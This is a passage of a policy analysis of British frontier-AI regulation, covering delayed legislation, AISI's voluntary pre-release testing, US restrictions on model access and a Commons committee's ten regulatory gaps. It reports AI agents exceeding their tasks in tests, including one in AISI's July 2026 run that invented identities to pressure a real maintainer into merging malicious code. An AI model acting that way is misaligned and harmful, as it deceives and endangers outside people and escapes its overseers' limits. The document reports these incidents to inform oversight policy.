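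Narayan told MPs that all of the incidents arose in testing or development, and that in some the developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards to find out what a model could do. He added that some test environments were badly configured, some tasks were impossible as set, and some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act as if they were after they reached the real internet. He concluded that existing good practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them.

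His conclusion can support a case for or against a law. If known precautions were enough, Britain may need better guidance rather than new legal duties. But OpenAI and Anthropic have more money and expertise than almost any other company in the field, and AISI is the government's own specialist body. If all three failed to take known precautions while these were voluntary, that is a reason to make them compulsory.

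Narayan also conceded that the organisations the agents attacked had met the cyber security standards of their own countries. Stronger defences for potential victims may therefore not be enough, yet most of the measures in his statement aimed to provide them. They included £210 million for the security of public services and £90 million for resilience in the wider economy. A further £115 million would pay for work on AI and biological threats and for a government team to respond to incidents involving agents. He said he would consider clearer protections against autonomous systems in the cyber security framework, a code of practice or technical guidance, but he did not propose any duty on AI developers.

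### Pressure for a law in September

Campaigners and MPs were asking for much more. On the day of Narayan's statement, speakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI, safeguards in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and a statutory footing for AISI. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* that both researchers and legislators backed new rules.

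The same week, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. The bill would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is more capable than people at most intellectual work. According to UnHerd (2026), Sobel said that the heads of AI companies put the chance of AI ending all human life at between 10% and 25%. UnHerd's own writer was sceptical, citing the many catastrophes that people have already survived. The percentages are personal guesses that nobody has a method for checking. They are still awkward for defenders of voluntary arrangements, because those arrangements rely on the judgement of the people who made the guesses.

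Backbench bills rarely become law without government support. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a broader AI bill and a single regulator.

Ministers responded by changing their tone. Louise Haigh, the First Secretary, prepared a speech for the Trades Union Congress saying that the government had to "heed the warnings" of those developing the technology, according to LBC's *UK will 'heed the warnings' about AI risks*. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the approach to regulation. In his reply of 23 September, Narayan (2026) denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before. He enclosed an article he had written for the Times as a statement of the government's approach. He told Byrne that the overriding priority was the safety and security of the British people,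 and that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That range presumably includes a law on frontier developers, but he did not mention one or give a date for deciding.

### The October package and the cyber bill

In his speech on 12 October, Narayan promised to legislate wherever necessary, and the government published accompanying measures. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that officials would extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on defending its networks, would plan for a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and further than the incidents governments are used to handling.

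The legal measures were much less definite. The government would "explore" strengthening parts of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from new AI risks, including loss of control. It would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. Narayan was firmer with the companies, saying they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but this was a request and no British law would have required them to comply.

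The bill mainly regulates the organisations that attackers target. It covers essential services such as health, energy, water and transport, and it brings in data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. All of these organisations would have to manage cyber risks and report serious attacks. An AI developer that ran a large data centre in Britain would presumably be covered, but its duties would concern the security of the data centre, not the behaviour of its models.

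If an agent escaped from a test in California and disabled a British hospital's booking system, the hospital would have to report the attack within 24 hours and could be fined if its defences were poor. The bill, as ministers have described it, would not require the developer to tell anyone in Britain. Near misses are an even harder problem, because if the developer caught the agent before it reached the hospital, the hospital would have no attack to report and only the developer would know what had happened.

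Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar objection in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, pointing out that ministers had promised only to consider, explore or look at the measures. They had set no timetable, she said, and had given regulators no extra powers and developers no duties. In her view, the most modest of the ideas was a requirement to report incidents, and even that might apply only to the operators of essential services. Her criticism matches the text of the package. The Cabinet Office said it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests that officials had hospitals and utilities in mind.

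The amendment on inspecting AI companies, which Smith reported in October, partly answers Polo on powers. It would be the first measure in this history to give the state legal power over a frontier developer's models. But it would not require every developer to have a model tested before release. Ministers would have to decide to use the power, perhaps against an American company and over American objections. 10 Downing Street did not mention the power when it summarised the bill on 30 November, and the only amendment it announced was a commitment to review whether the rules should cover government services.

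### Burnham's guardrails and the Manchester Compact

At the United Nations in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" to help agree a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. According to Hughes, in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, British officials had also told developers that they expected full visibility of new models, and had threatened to legislate for it.

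Burnham went further at the Liaison Committee on 30 November. He told MPs that AI tools had enabled the attack that forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. He also read from a letter in which AISI warned him that AI capabilities could outpace the ability to control them. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, he said there had been more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He was most concerned about AI systems that build their successors with little or no human involvement.

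He asked for international agreement on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

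The guardrails on openness and independent checks are close to what many supporters of a British law want. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* described the proposals as including duties for the companies, but Burnham announced no means of enforcing them, so for the time being they were requests. The first guardrail differs from the others because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system will do what people want, whereas a company could start reporting incidents tomorrow.

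Burnham hopes the G20 will adopt the guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" when its leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before an earlier G20 meeting in Miami. At home, the new Cabinet committee on AI will oversee the government's work on the opportunities and risks.

The G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member, so Trump could block the compact or reduce it to generalities. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted Burnham's warning with Trump's priority of winning a race against China. Even if every leader signed, the compact would be a political commitment rather than a treaty, and companies would have no new legal duty in Britain until Parliament created one.

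International work on frontier AI has moved ahead of a domestic law, though ministers have not said that international agreement must come first. The compact has a summit and a date, and AISI has a deadline for its standards, but the law promised in 2024 has neither a draft nor a timetable. Downing Street called urgently for the agreement and offered the cyber bill as the main legal measure at home, without mentioning a law on frontier developers. If the government waited for the compact, it would legislate in 2028 at the earliest, near the end of the Parliament in which Labour had promised to act.

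The position had not changed by early December. Narayan told Times Radio that he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction, according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. His long-term answer was to build AI in Britain, shaped by British values, so that the country would not be beholden to companies elsewhere. Narayan was using Clifford's argument for being an AI maker as a safety policy. It would take years to have any effect, and in the meantime the companies he worries about could still decline a test.

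### Reasons ministers have given

Ministers have never published a full explanation of why the bill has not appeared. They have defended the present arrangements in interviews and answers to MPs, mostly by giving reasons to wait.

Narayan's main argument is about access. Britain sees almost every frontier model from the major Western developers before release, and he says no other country outside the United States does. This access depends on trust between AISI and the companies, which Clifford wanted any law to preserve.

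Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister who served under Starmer, thinks that access and compulsion can be combined. He argued in September that there should be room to agree on mandatory testing of frontier models, designed not to damage competition between companies or countries. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* quoted him urging the government to sign a declaration, led by Finland and backed by more than 20 countries, that called for such testing. A developer that refused a legally required test might also have to give up its customers in Britain, which Starmer described as the third largest AI market in the world when he endorsed the action plan.

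However, a law could make a company hand over a model for testing, but it could not make the company's engineers volunteer their worries about it. A company could also release a model in Britain months late to avoid the test. Whether to legislate therefore depends on how much AISI learns from informal help and how likely the companies are to withdraw that help even without a law. In November the Commons business committee identified ten gaps in the present system, and it did not think the companies' goodwill was enough.

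A related argument is that Britain already regulates AI where people use it. Regulating use does not address the incidents of summer 2026, which all happened during testing or development. The compulsory pre-launch test that some supporters of a law favour would also have come too late to prevent them. An effective law would therefore have to cover what companies do with models inside their own laboratories. Licensing could do this if a company needed the licence before it trained or ran the model.

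Ministers also say the technology is changing quickly and they want to keep their choice of mechanism open. Parliament legislates slowly, and a law that defined a dangerous model by its size or its score on a particular test could be out of date within a year. The counterargument is that the main duties under discussion do not depend on the technology. A developer can report an incident or give an independent evaluator access whatever kind of model it builds, and regulators could update the technical details without a new Act.

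Waiting also becomes riskier the faster AI advances. In his September statement, Narayan cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length increases about fivefold in a year, roughly the time between Burnham's evidence and the Manchester summit.

Another reason is that other countries build most of the technology. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said in September that frontier AI comes mainly from the United States and China, and Narayan wrote that no country could address the risks alone. But the leading American companies have staff and customers in Britain, and a British law would have little hold only on a company that trained its models in America and had neither. Narayan argued in October that if the British state could not meaningfully control the technologies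 the country depends on, neither could its people, which is an argument for legal powers at least as much as for a British AI industry.

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence answer the point about foreign developers by presenting a domestic law as the first step towards an international agreement. The LabourList article cites OpenAI's admission that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to control it, and that this needs more technical work. Since companies are trying to build such systems anyway, the article calls for Parliament to make the attempt illegal, with AISI as the regulator, and for Britain to lead negotiations for an international ban. The law would have little direct effect on American laboratories. Its value would depend on whether other governments followed, and Trump's speech at the UN makes it hard to believe that his would.

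Narayan argued at Labour's conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer may train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other material without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which made an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. A company can therefore train a model abroad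 and still offer it to British users.

Copyright law also gives authors and photographers a claim over how others use their work, but it doesn't protect the people a dangerous model could harm. A developer could license all its training data and still produce a model just as capable of breaking into a hospital's network. Narayan's argument is also weak because his government wants to remove the obstacles he relied on, and the supposed ban will disappear if it succeeds. The action plan calls for far more computing power in Britain and for rules on the use of copyright material at least as competitive as the EU's.

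### Reasons others have reported

The anonymous sources of February 2025 said that the government was holding back the bill to please Trump's administration. This is the best-known explanation for the delay, though ministers have not confirmed it. The timing is consistent with it, since in the same month Vance, the American Vice President, attacked "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. But timing is weak evidence of motive, and the sources may have known only some of the reasons.

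Jones gave a similar explanation on the record, though as a former minister describing his successors. He said AISI's special access to American models was part of the reason the government would want to stay in step with Washington. The Cabinet Office said in October that AISI's latest evaluations followed work with developers and the US government, which is consistent with his account. Burnham has come close to confirming the general approach. Before his first meeting with Trump, he said he was looking for a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without more guardrails, and that he wanted to assure the President of this.

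Jones argued that Britain should sign the Finnish declaration anyway and offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply it. Burnham did not sign, although he said that his G20 plan would bring together other countries' initiatives. The case for staying aligned with the United States has weakened since then. Trump opposes any global scheme of control, and Burnham is publicly organising one, so Britain has already accepted some diplomatic friction without gaining a law. Opinion in the American industry has also shifted. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI legislation that included testing, audits and independent evaluators. A company may support rules in general and still fight those that would bind it, but ministers can no longer assume that every developer would oppose a British law.

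Investment is another likely reason, though ministers have rarely given it in public. Jackson reported that stricter rules might discourage companies such as Google and Meta from expanding in Britain, and cited a Microsoft report that put the cost of a five-year delay in rolling out AI at over £150 billion. That estimate is for slower adoption across the whole economy, and a law on a handful of developers would cause a loss of that kind only if they kept their products out of Britain for years. Kyle originally argued that the law would attract investment by ending uncertainty, and nobody in government has explained why that stopped being true. The LabourList author applies the government's own claim about safety and growth to the missing law, arguing that the country cannot safely use AI for growth without regulating the most advanced systems.

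The same author put the delay down to "competing priorities", which may be the simplest explanation. A new government has limited parliamentary time, and until 2026 it was easy to put off dealing with the dangers of frontier AI. Burnham told MPs that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the Financial Times wrote that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July. By the end of November he was chairing a committee on AI and calling it a tipping point. He promised MPs that the government would pass the cyber bill, but gave no date for a law on frontier developers.

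## What the AI Security Institute can do without legal powers

The leading AI companies have usually let AISI test their models before release, although no law requires them to. In September 2026 the institute lost part of this access, and the American government asked two companies to hold their new models back.

### How a voluntary test works

The developer decides whether AISI gets a model at all, and only legislation could change this, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Publicity was about the only penalty available when developers reportedly refused access in AISI's first year. The Commons science committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had broken its Bletchley promise, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

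A developer that agrees to testing gives AISI more access than it gives its customers. Companies usually fit frontier models with filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a test that went wrong in July 2026, says that AISI can switch these off as a trusted testing partner. Its staff can then measure the most a model can do, which is useful because somebody may eventually get round the filters.

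AISI normally tests a model before its public release, when the developer has usually finished most of the training and may already be using the model internally. It sometimes tests later versions too. AISI discusses its findings with the developer, advises the government and publishes some of its evaluations. It has good reason to keep some details secret, such as how to get round a filter, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how often its advice changes anything.

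If AISI and a developer disagree about a risk, the developer decides what to do. In August 2026 Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, disputed the idea that AISI already provides the protection a law would, pointing out that it can advise a company on reducing a serious risk but cannot make the company act. Ministers have no specific power to stop the launch either.

### Testing Claude Mythos

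AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, show what voluntary access can produce. AISI used cyber ranges, which are realistic simulated networks. In a range, AISI gives an AI agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leaves it to carry out the many steps of an attack alone.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A month later AISI published results for a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed a range called The Last Ones, presumably the one from April, in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, another range, which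 it did in three of ten attempts.

With only ten attempts, a rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the model had improved. The scores are also weak evidence of what a member of the public could do, since AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions. They are more useful as a warning to people who defend real networks.

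Anthropic had already decided that Mythos was too powerful for general release, so AISI was confirming a danger that the developer acknowledged. AISI's success with Mythos is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer thought AISI was wrong.

### The interruption of September 2026

Anthropic released a later model, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations received the model. Anthropic did not explain the decision, but said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

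OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, cited that test in a letter to a parliamentary committee, where he acknowledged that AISI had not had access to Anthropic's latest model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as saying that AISI's trusted relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". He was defending the quality of AISI's access, but trusted relationships do not guarantee it.

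On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

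In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to the companies' launches of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. When the story appeared, it was too late to test any of these models before release. The loss of Mythos 5.1 is better documented, because AISI's director confirmed it.

Some later reports called the request a ban or a block. The companies had reason to take it seriously. In June the US government had imposed temporary export restrictions that cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Ten days earlier, the White House had published an executive order under which the US government would preview the most capable models before any other trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the preview as nominally voluntary. A company that had just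 lost its foreign customers was unlikely to refuse.

A senior American official gave security as the reason, telling Politico that the United States wanted to protect its own systems before its partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model and that the developers were American companies. The explanation is plausible, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could find them in American government systems. But it does not explain why a close ally could not test the same model at the same time.

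British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Washington was increasingly treating its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The EU's cybersecurity agency did not have Mythos 5.1 either, though it began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

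The cause of the Mythos 5.1 decision is uncertain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes it to the White House request, but Anthropic released the model more than three weeks before anyone reported that request. The request may have been made weeks before it was reported, or Anthropic may have been following the June order on its own initiative.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the United States had reversed course after lobbying by Narayan, and Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) carried the news the next day. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Narayan confirmed in his speech of 12 October that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that AISI had resumed testing their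 models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but it lasted 40 days if it began with the launch of Mythos 5.1.

Academics had warned MPs at a briefing in early July that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). The Commons science committee published a similar warning the next day.

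AISI needs both the developer's consent and the US government's tolerance to get access to an American model. Good relations with a company's engineers offer little protection if the White House objects. Narayan recovered access by persuasion, and the present administration or a future one could withdraw it again.

A British law would have helped if Washington had merely made a request, because a company could have replied that the law obliged it to share the model. But under an export ban like the one in June, the company would have had to obey American law, and Britain could only have kept the model off its own market.

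### AISI's own test incident

Developers who lend AISI an unfiltered model also have to trust it to run dangerous tests safely. One of its tests went wrong in July 2026, when AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

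In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

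The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine of the ten runs. AISI ran Mythos 5 on the ranges 43 times, so it misbehaved in about one run in five. This can't be treated as a general rate, because the runs were not independent. Agents in some runs found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI had also set up the task wrongly in some runs, which made it look as though the agent could succeed only by going beyond its instructions, but agents misbehaved in correctly configured runs too.

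AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so this was not an escape from an isolated environment. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone. This had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and AISI conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider. The activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic three days later. Staff then shut down every run within an hour.

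AISI has since required staff to justify giving an agent internet access, which had been the default on its cyber ranges. It is adding finer controls over what an agent can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It is also auditing old evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed, and it planned an outside review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

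These are sensible changes, and AISI published an unusually frank account of its mistakes. But it disclosed the incident voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed theirs. If Parliament required AI developers to report such incidents, it would be odd to exempt a government laboratory that runs the same models with fewer filters.

### Ten gaps and a proposed bill

By the autumn, several groups wanted a body with legal powers alongside AISI. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute had called for a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and step in when harm came to light. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarised the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that AISI's testing was disconnected from regulatory action.

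The Commons business committee heard evidence on the question on 13 October, first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from four large developers, and finally from AISI and senior officials. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

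The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), followed on 18 November 2026. It praises AISI's work and lists ten gaps that AISI cannot fill. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so the government cannot easily dismiss the report as opposition politics. The committee agreed the text only four weeks after that first hearing, though it also drew on evidence it had taken in April.

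The gaps are easier to follow if one groups them by what closing each would let the state do.

| Power for the state | Gaps, with the committee's numbering | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| See | No statutory access to models (II); no compulsory incident reporting (VI); weak protection for whistleblowers (X) | Companies decide what to show, and staff who speak out take a personal risk |
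| Verify | No independent verification of safety claims (III); no safety evidence required before release (V) | Developers judge their own models by their own standards |
| Stop | No definition of acceptable harm or risk (I); weak controls on training, containment and internal use (IV); no power to halt deployment (VII); weak safeguards for irreversible releases (VIII) | The developer decides |
| Compensate | Inadequate liability and redress (IX) | Injured people rely on general law, such as negligence |

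When companies cooperate, AISI can partly fill the gaps in detecting and verifying problems, but it can do almost nothing about the gaps in stopping harm and compensating those affected. Whistleblowers help with detection because a regulator may otherwise never hear of a problem inside a laboratory. According to the Society for Computers & Law, former employees told the committee that contracts, commercial pressure and the risk of losing money discourage staff from raising concerns.

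The lack of an agreed threshold for what makes a model unsafe may be the hardest gap to close, and the power to block a release depends on closing it. Developers assured MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but their thresholds for "unsafe" differed. Without an agreed threshold, a regulator would have to set its own standard each time it considered blocking a release. The committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, AISI to supply technical evidence, and the regulator to enforce the result.

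Gap VIII concerns open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. A developer can switch off an online service but cannot recall downloaded copies. The committee notes that Chinese developers make a growing number of these models, which puts them outside the voluntary cooperation AISI relies on and largely outside British law.

The committee's main recommendation is an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would give a separate regulator the power to check safety claims, pause training, block a release and suspend a service already in use. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims, and a significant change to a system would trigger a new assessment. The committee also recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and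 an international convention. It adds that seeking an international agreement must not delay protection at home.

The government had published no formal reply by early December 2026. One is due in January 2027, because governments normally answer a select committee within two months. The nearest thing to a response was Burnham's evidence of 30 November. Two days earlier he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and 10 Downing Street said that he "pressed both" on what their research was showing. He was asking them for openness that the committee wants to make compulsory.

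### A fault found a week before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model next Monday, and AISI finds today that a person with little skill can get round the model's filters and use it to break into hospital networks. The developer disagrees, saying that AISI's testers are experts, that their simulated hospital was badly defended, and that the company will watch for misuse after the launch. AISI thinks criminals will manage what its testers did, and both could be arguing in good faith.

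Under the present system, AISI gives the developer its results and suggests a fix, but the developer can launch on Monday regardless. It may well accept the fix, since it has a reputation to protect. If it refuses, AISI can brief Narayan, who can phone the chief executive, and the National Cyber Security Centre can warn hospitals. AISI could also publish its findings, but it might then lose access to the developer's next model.

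Under the committee's system, much of the work would come earlier. Ministers would already have defined how much help with cyber-attacks is unacceptable, and the developer would have submitted its safety evidence and let independent evaluators examine the model. AISI would pass its finding to the regulator, which could delay the launch while somebody checked the finding. The developer would have to fix the filters before launching in Britain if AISI was right, but if AISI was wrong, the state's mistake would have cost the company some weeks of sales. The committee accepts that firms are entitled to a right of challenge, which matters a good deal in that case.

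A week is not long for any of this. The regulator would need the power to delay a launch on incomplete evidence, and the developer's lawyers would certainly contest how much evidence was enough. The developer could still launch in the United States on Monday as planned, and a criminal could use the model there to attack a British hospital. If the model was open-weight, anyone in Britain could download it too. Blocking a British release protects people best against harm from British customers using the product.

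If Parliament had only put AISI on a statutory footing, as ministers once intended, AISI would have found the same fault and received the same answer, and the developer would still have launched on Monday. The Act might have made AISI's director more willing to displease a minister, and might even have required AISI to publish serious findings, which would have put some pressure on the developer. But nobody would have had the authority to decide whether AISI or the developer was right and make the other comply.

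A legal right of access, like the one the October amendment to the cyber bill might provide, would not settle the disagreement either. In this example, AISI already has the model but has no power to delay its launch.

### One body or two

The main argument against compulsion is that developers would volunteer less information to AISI if its findings could stop a launch. The same argument is behind Clifford's condition about trust. An engineer who might have suggested where a model is likely to fail could instead leave the company's lawyers to deal with AISI.

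A similar argument applies to staff. AISI pays less than the private sector but has still attracted strong researchers, presumably in part because they can work on models that few people outside the companies see. Some might leave if their job became preparing legal cases, and others might leave if AISI lost access to the models, which could also happen under the voluntary system.

The committee takes these worries seriously. It says that voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made AISI's work possible, and that the government must protect and strengthen both. The committee would do this by keeping the regulator separate.

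Keeping AISI separate from the regulator should work fairly well for AISI's staff, who could go on doing research in a research institute. But the regulator would need its own specialists to understand AISI's evidence, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool.

It would do less to preserve cooperation. The committee wants AISI to supply technical evidence, so a developer would know that whatever it told AISI could soon reach the regulator. Parliament could restrict what AISI passes on. Australia is considering a limited version of this idea. Its government announced on 10 November that it would require independent evaluation of frontier models and prompt reporting of incidents, with a new regulator to enforce both. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman, reports that a parliamentary committee then proposed barring regulators from basing penalties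 on certain information that companies must disclose about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently.

A rule like that could make developers less afraid of being honest, but it would need an exception for serious danger. If an engineer told AISI in confidence about the fault in the hospital example, AISI would have to be free to warn the regulator in time for it to act. The exception would cover the conversations that developers most want to keep private, so some loss of candour seems unavoidable.

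A single body would avoid delays in passing evidence between organisations and would need fewer specialists. But it would sometimes have to judge itself. In July, AISI staff ran the test in which agents acted against real people. If AISI were also the regulator, it would have had to decide whether its own precautions were good enough and whether to suspend its own work. This is a strong reason to have two bodies, even if developers would cooperate just as much with a regulator.

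Developers also have reasons to keep working with AISI under a stricter law. They get expert testing they would struggle to find elsewhere in government. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said in September that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The Australian committee suggested that companies training models abroad could meet its proposed requirements through the international network of safety institutes. If Australia adopts that idea, an AISI evaluation might help a company sell its model there.

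On balance, the case for leaving access voluntary looks weaker than it did before September. AISI has already lost access once under the voluntary system, and nobody knows how much cooperation it would lose under a British law. The more serious worry about a law is the American reaction. McBride's point about Washington suggests that American officials could see early testing abroad as an attempt to govern American technology, and a compulsory test would look more like one. The American government might then stop companies from sending Britain the models that British law entitled it to test.

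Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on seeing models early. It could develop Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use, and do more research on how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. It could also help British assurance firms meet the standards public buyers need, although ministers would have to widen its remit. Such work would keep AISI useful if the White House blocked early access to models again. It would not help AISI find a fault like the one in the hospital example, because AISI would first have to see the model.

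## Why the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, a month after he published the action plan. He said its work would stay the same. Critics thought the institute was turning away from people harmed by everyday AI. A kinder explanation is that the new name was meant to protect the institute, so that it could keep studying the dangers of AI when "safety" had become politically awkward in London and Washington.

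### The announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, days after the Paris summit where Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

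Some of the work was new. AISI gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make images of child abuse. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on what frontier models can do in fields with both civilian and military uses. Kyle told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including those that anyone can download. In his speech, he mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had surprised the industry a few weeks earlier. He said the government could not discuss the test results in public but would share them with its allies.

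AISI's remit would not cover bias or freedom of speech. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's staff were scientists and that it was not their job to decide what counts as discrimination. He thought the change brought AISI into line with what most people would expect of it. He also said that testing was "not a barrier to market access" and did not block innovation.

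The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The government was making Anthropic a partner in its growth plans while more clearly defining the role of the body that tests the company's models.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected the priorities AISI's team had "always focused on". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, had said much the same on the day of the announcement. They were right about the security work. Before the institute existed, Rishi Sunak justified it partly by arguing that only governments could properly assess national security risks, according to Tech Monitor's *Rishi Sunak reveals UK will establish world’s first AI safety institute*.

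But the original remit was wider than Kyle suggested. In a 2023 paper, the UK government listed four areas for AISI's early tests: dangerous capabilities, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The tests of effects on society were to cover biased outputs, systemic discrimination, harm to privacy, manipulation and damage to democracy. The government also specified that both safety and security were in scope.

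### What each word covered

Kyle used "security" for serious threats to the public or the state, whether from a criminal, a hostile government or an AI system itself. His critics used "safety" for protection against harm from AI in general, including unfair treatment. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* used slightly different definitions, in which security meant defence against cyber-attacks, crime and threats to the nation, and safety also covered misinformation from chatbots and the effects of models on society.

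Engineers often use "security" more narrowly, to mean protecting an AI system from theft or tampering. AISI does some of this work too, but the argument in February 2025 was not about that.

If an employer's software for ranking job applicants marks women down, that is a safety problem in the critics' sense. Under its 2023 remit, AISI might have tested the software's underlying general-purpose model for bias, though it would probably never have looked at the employer's product. Under Kyle's definition, the whole problem is outside AISI's work because it is not a security threat, even if the software rejects thousands of women.

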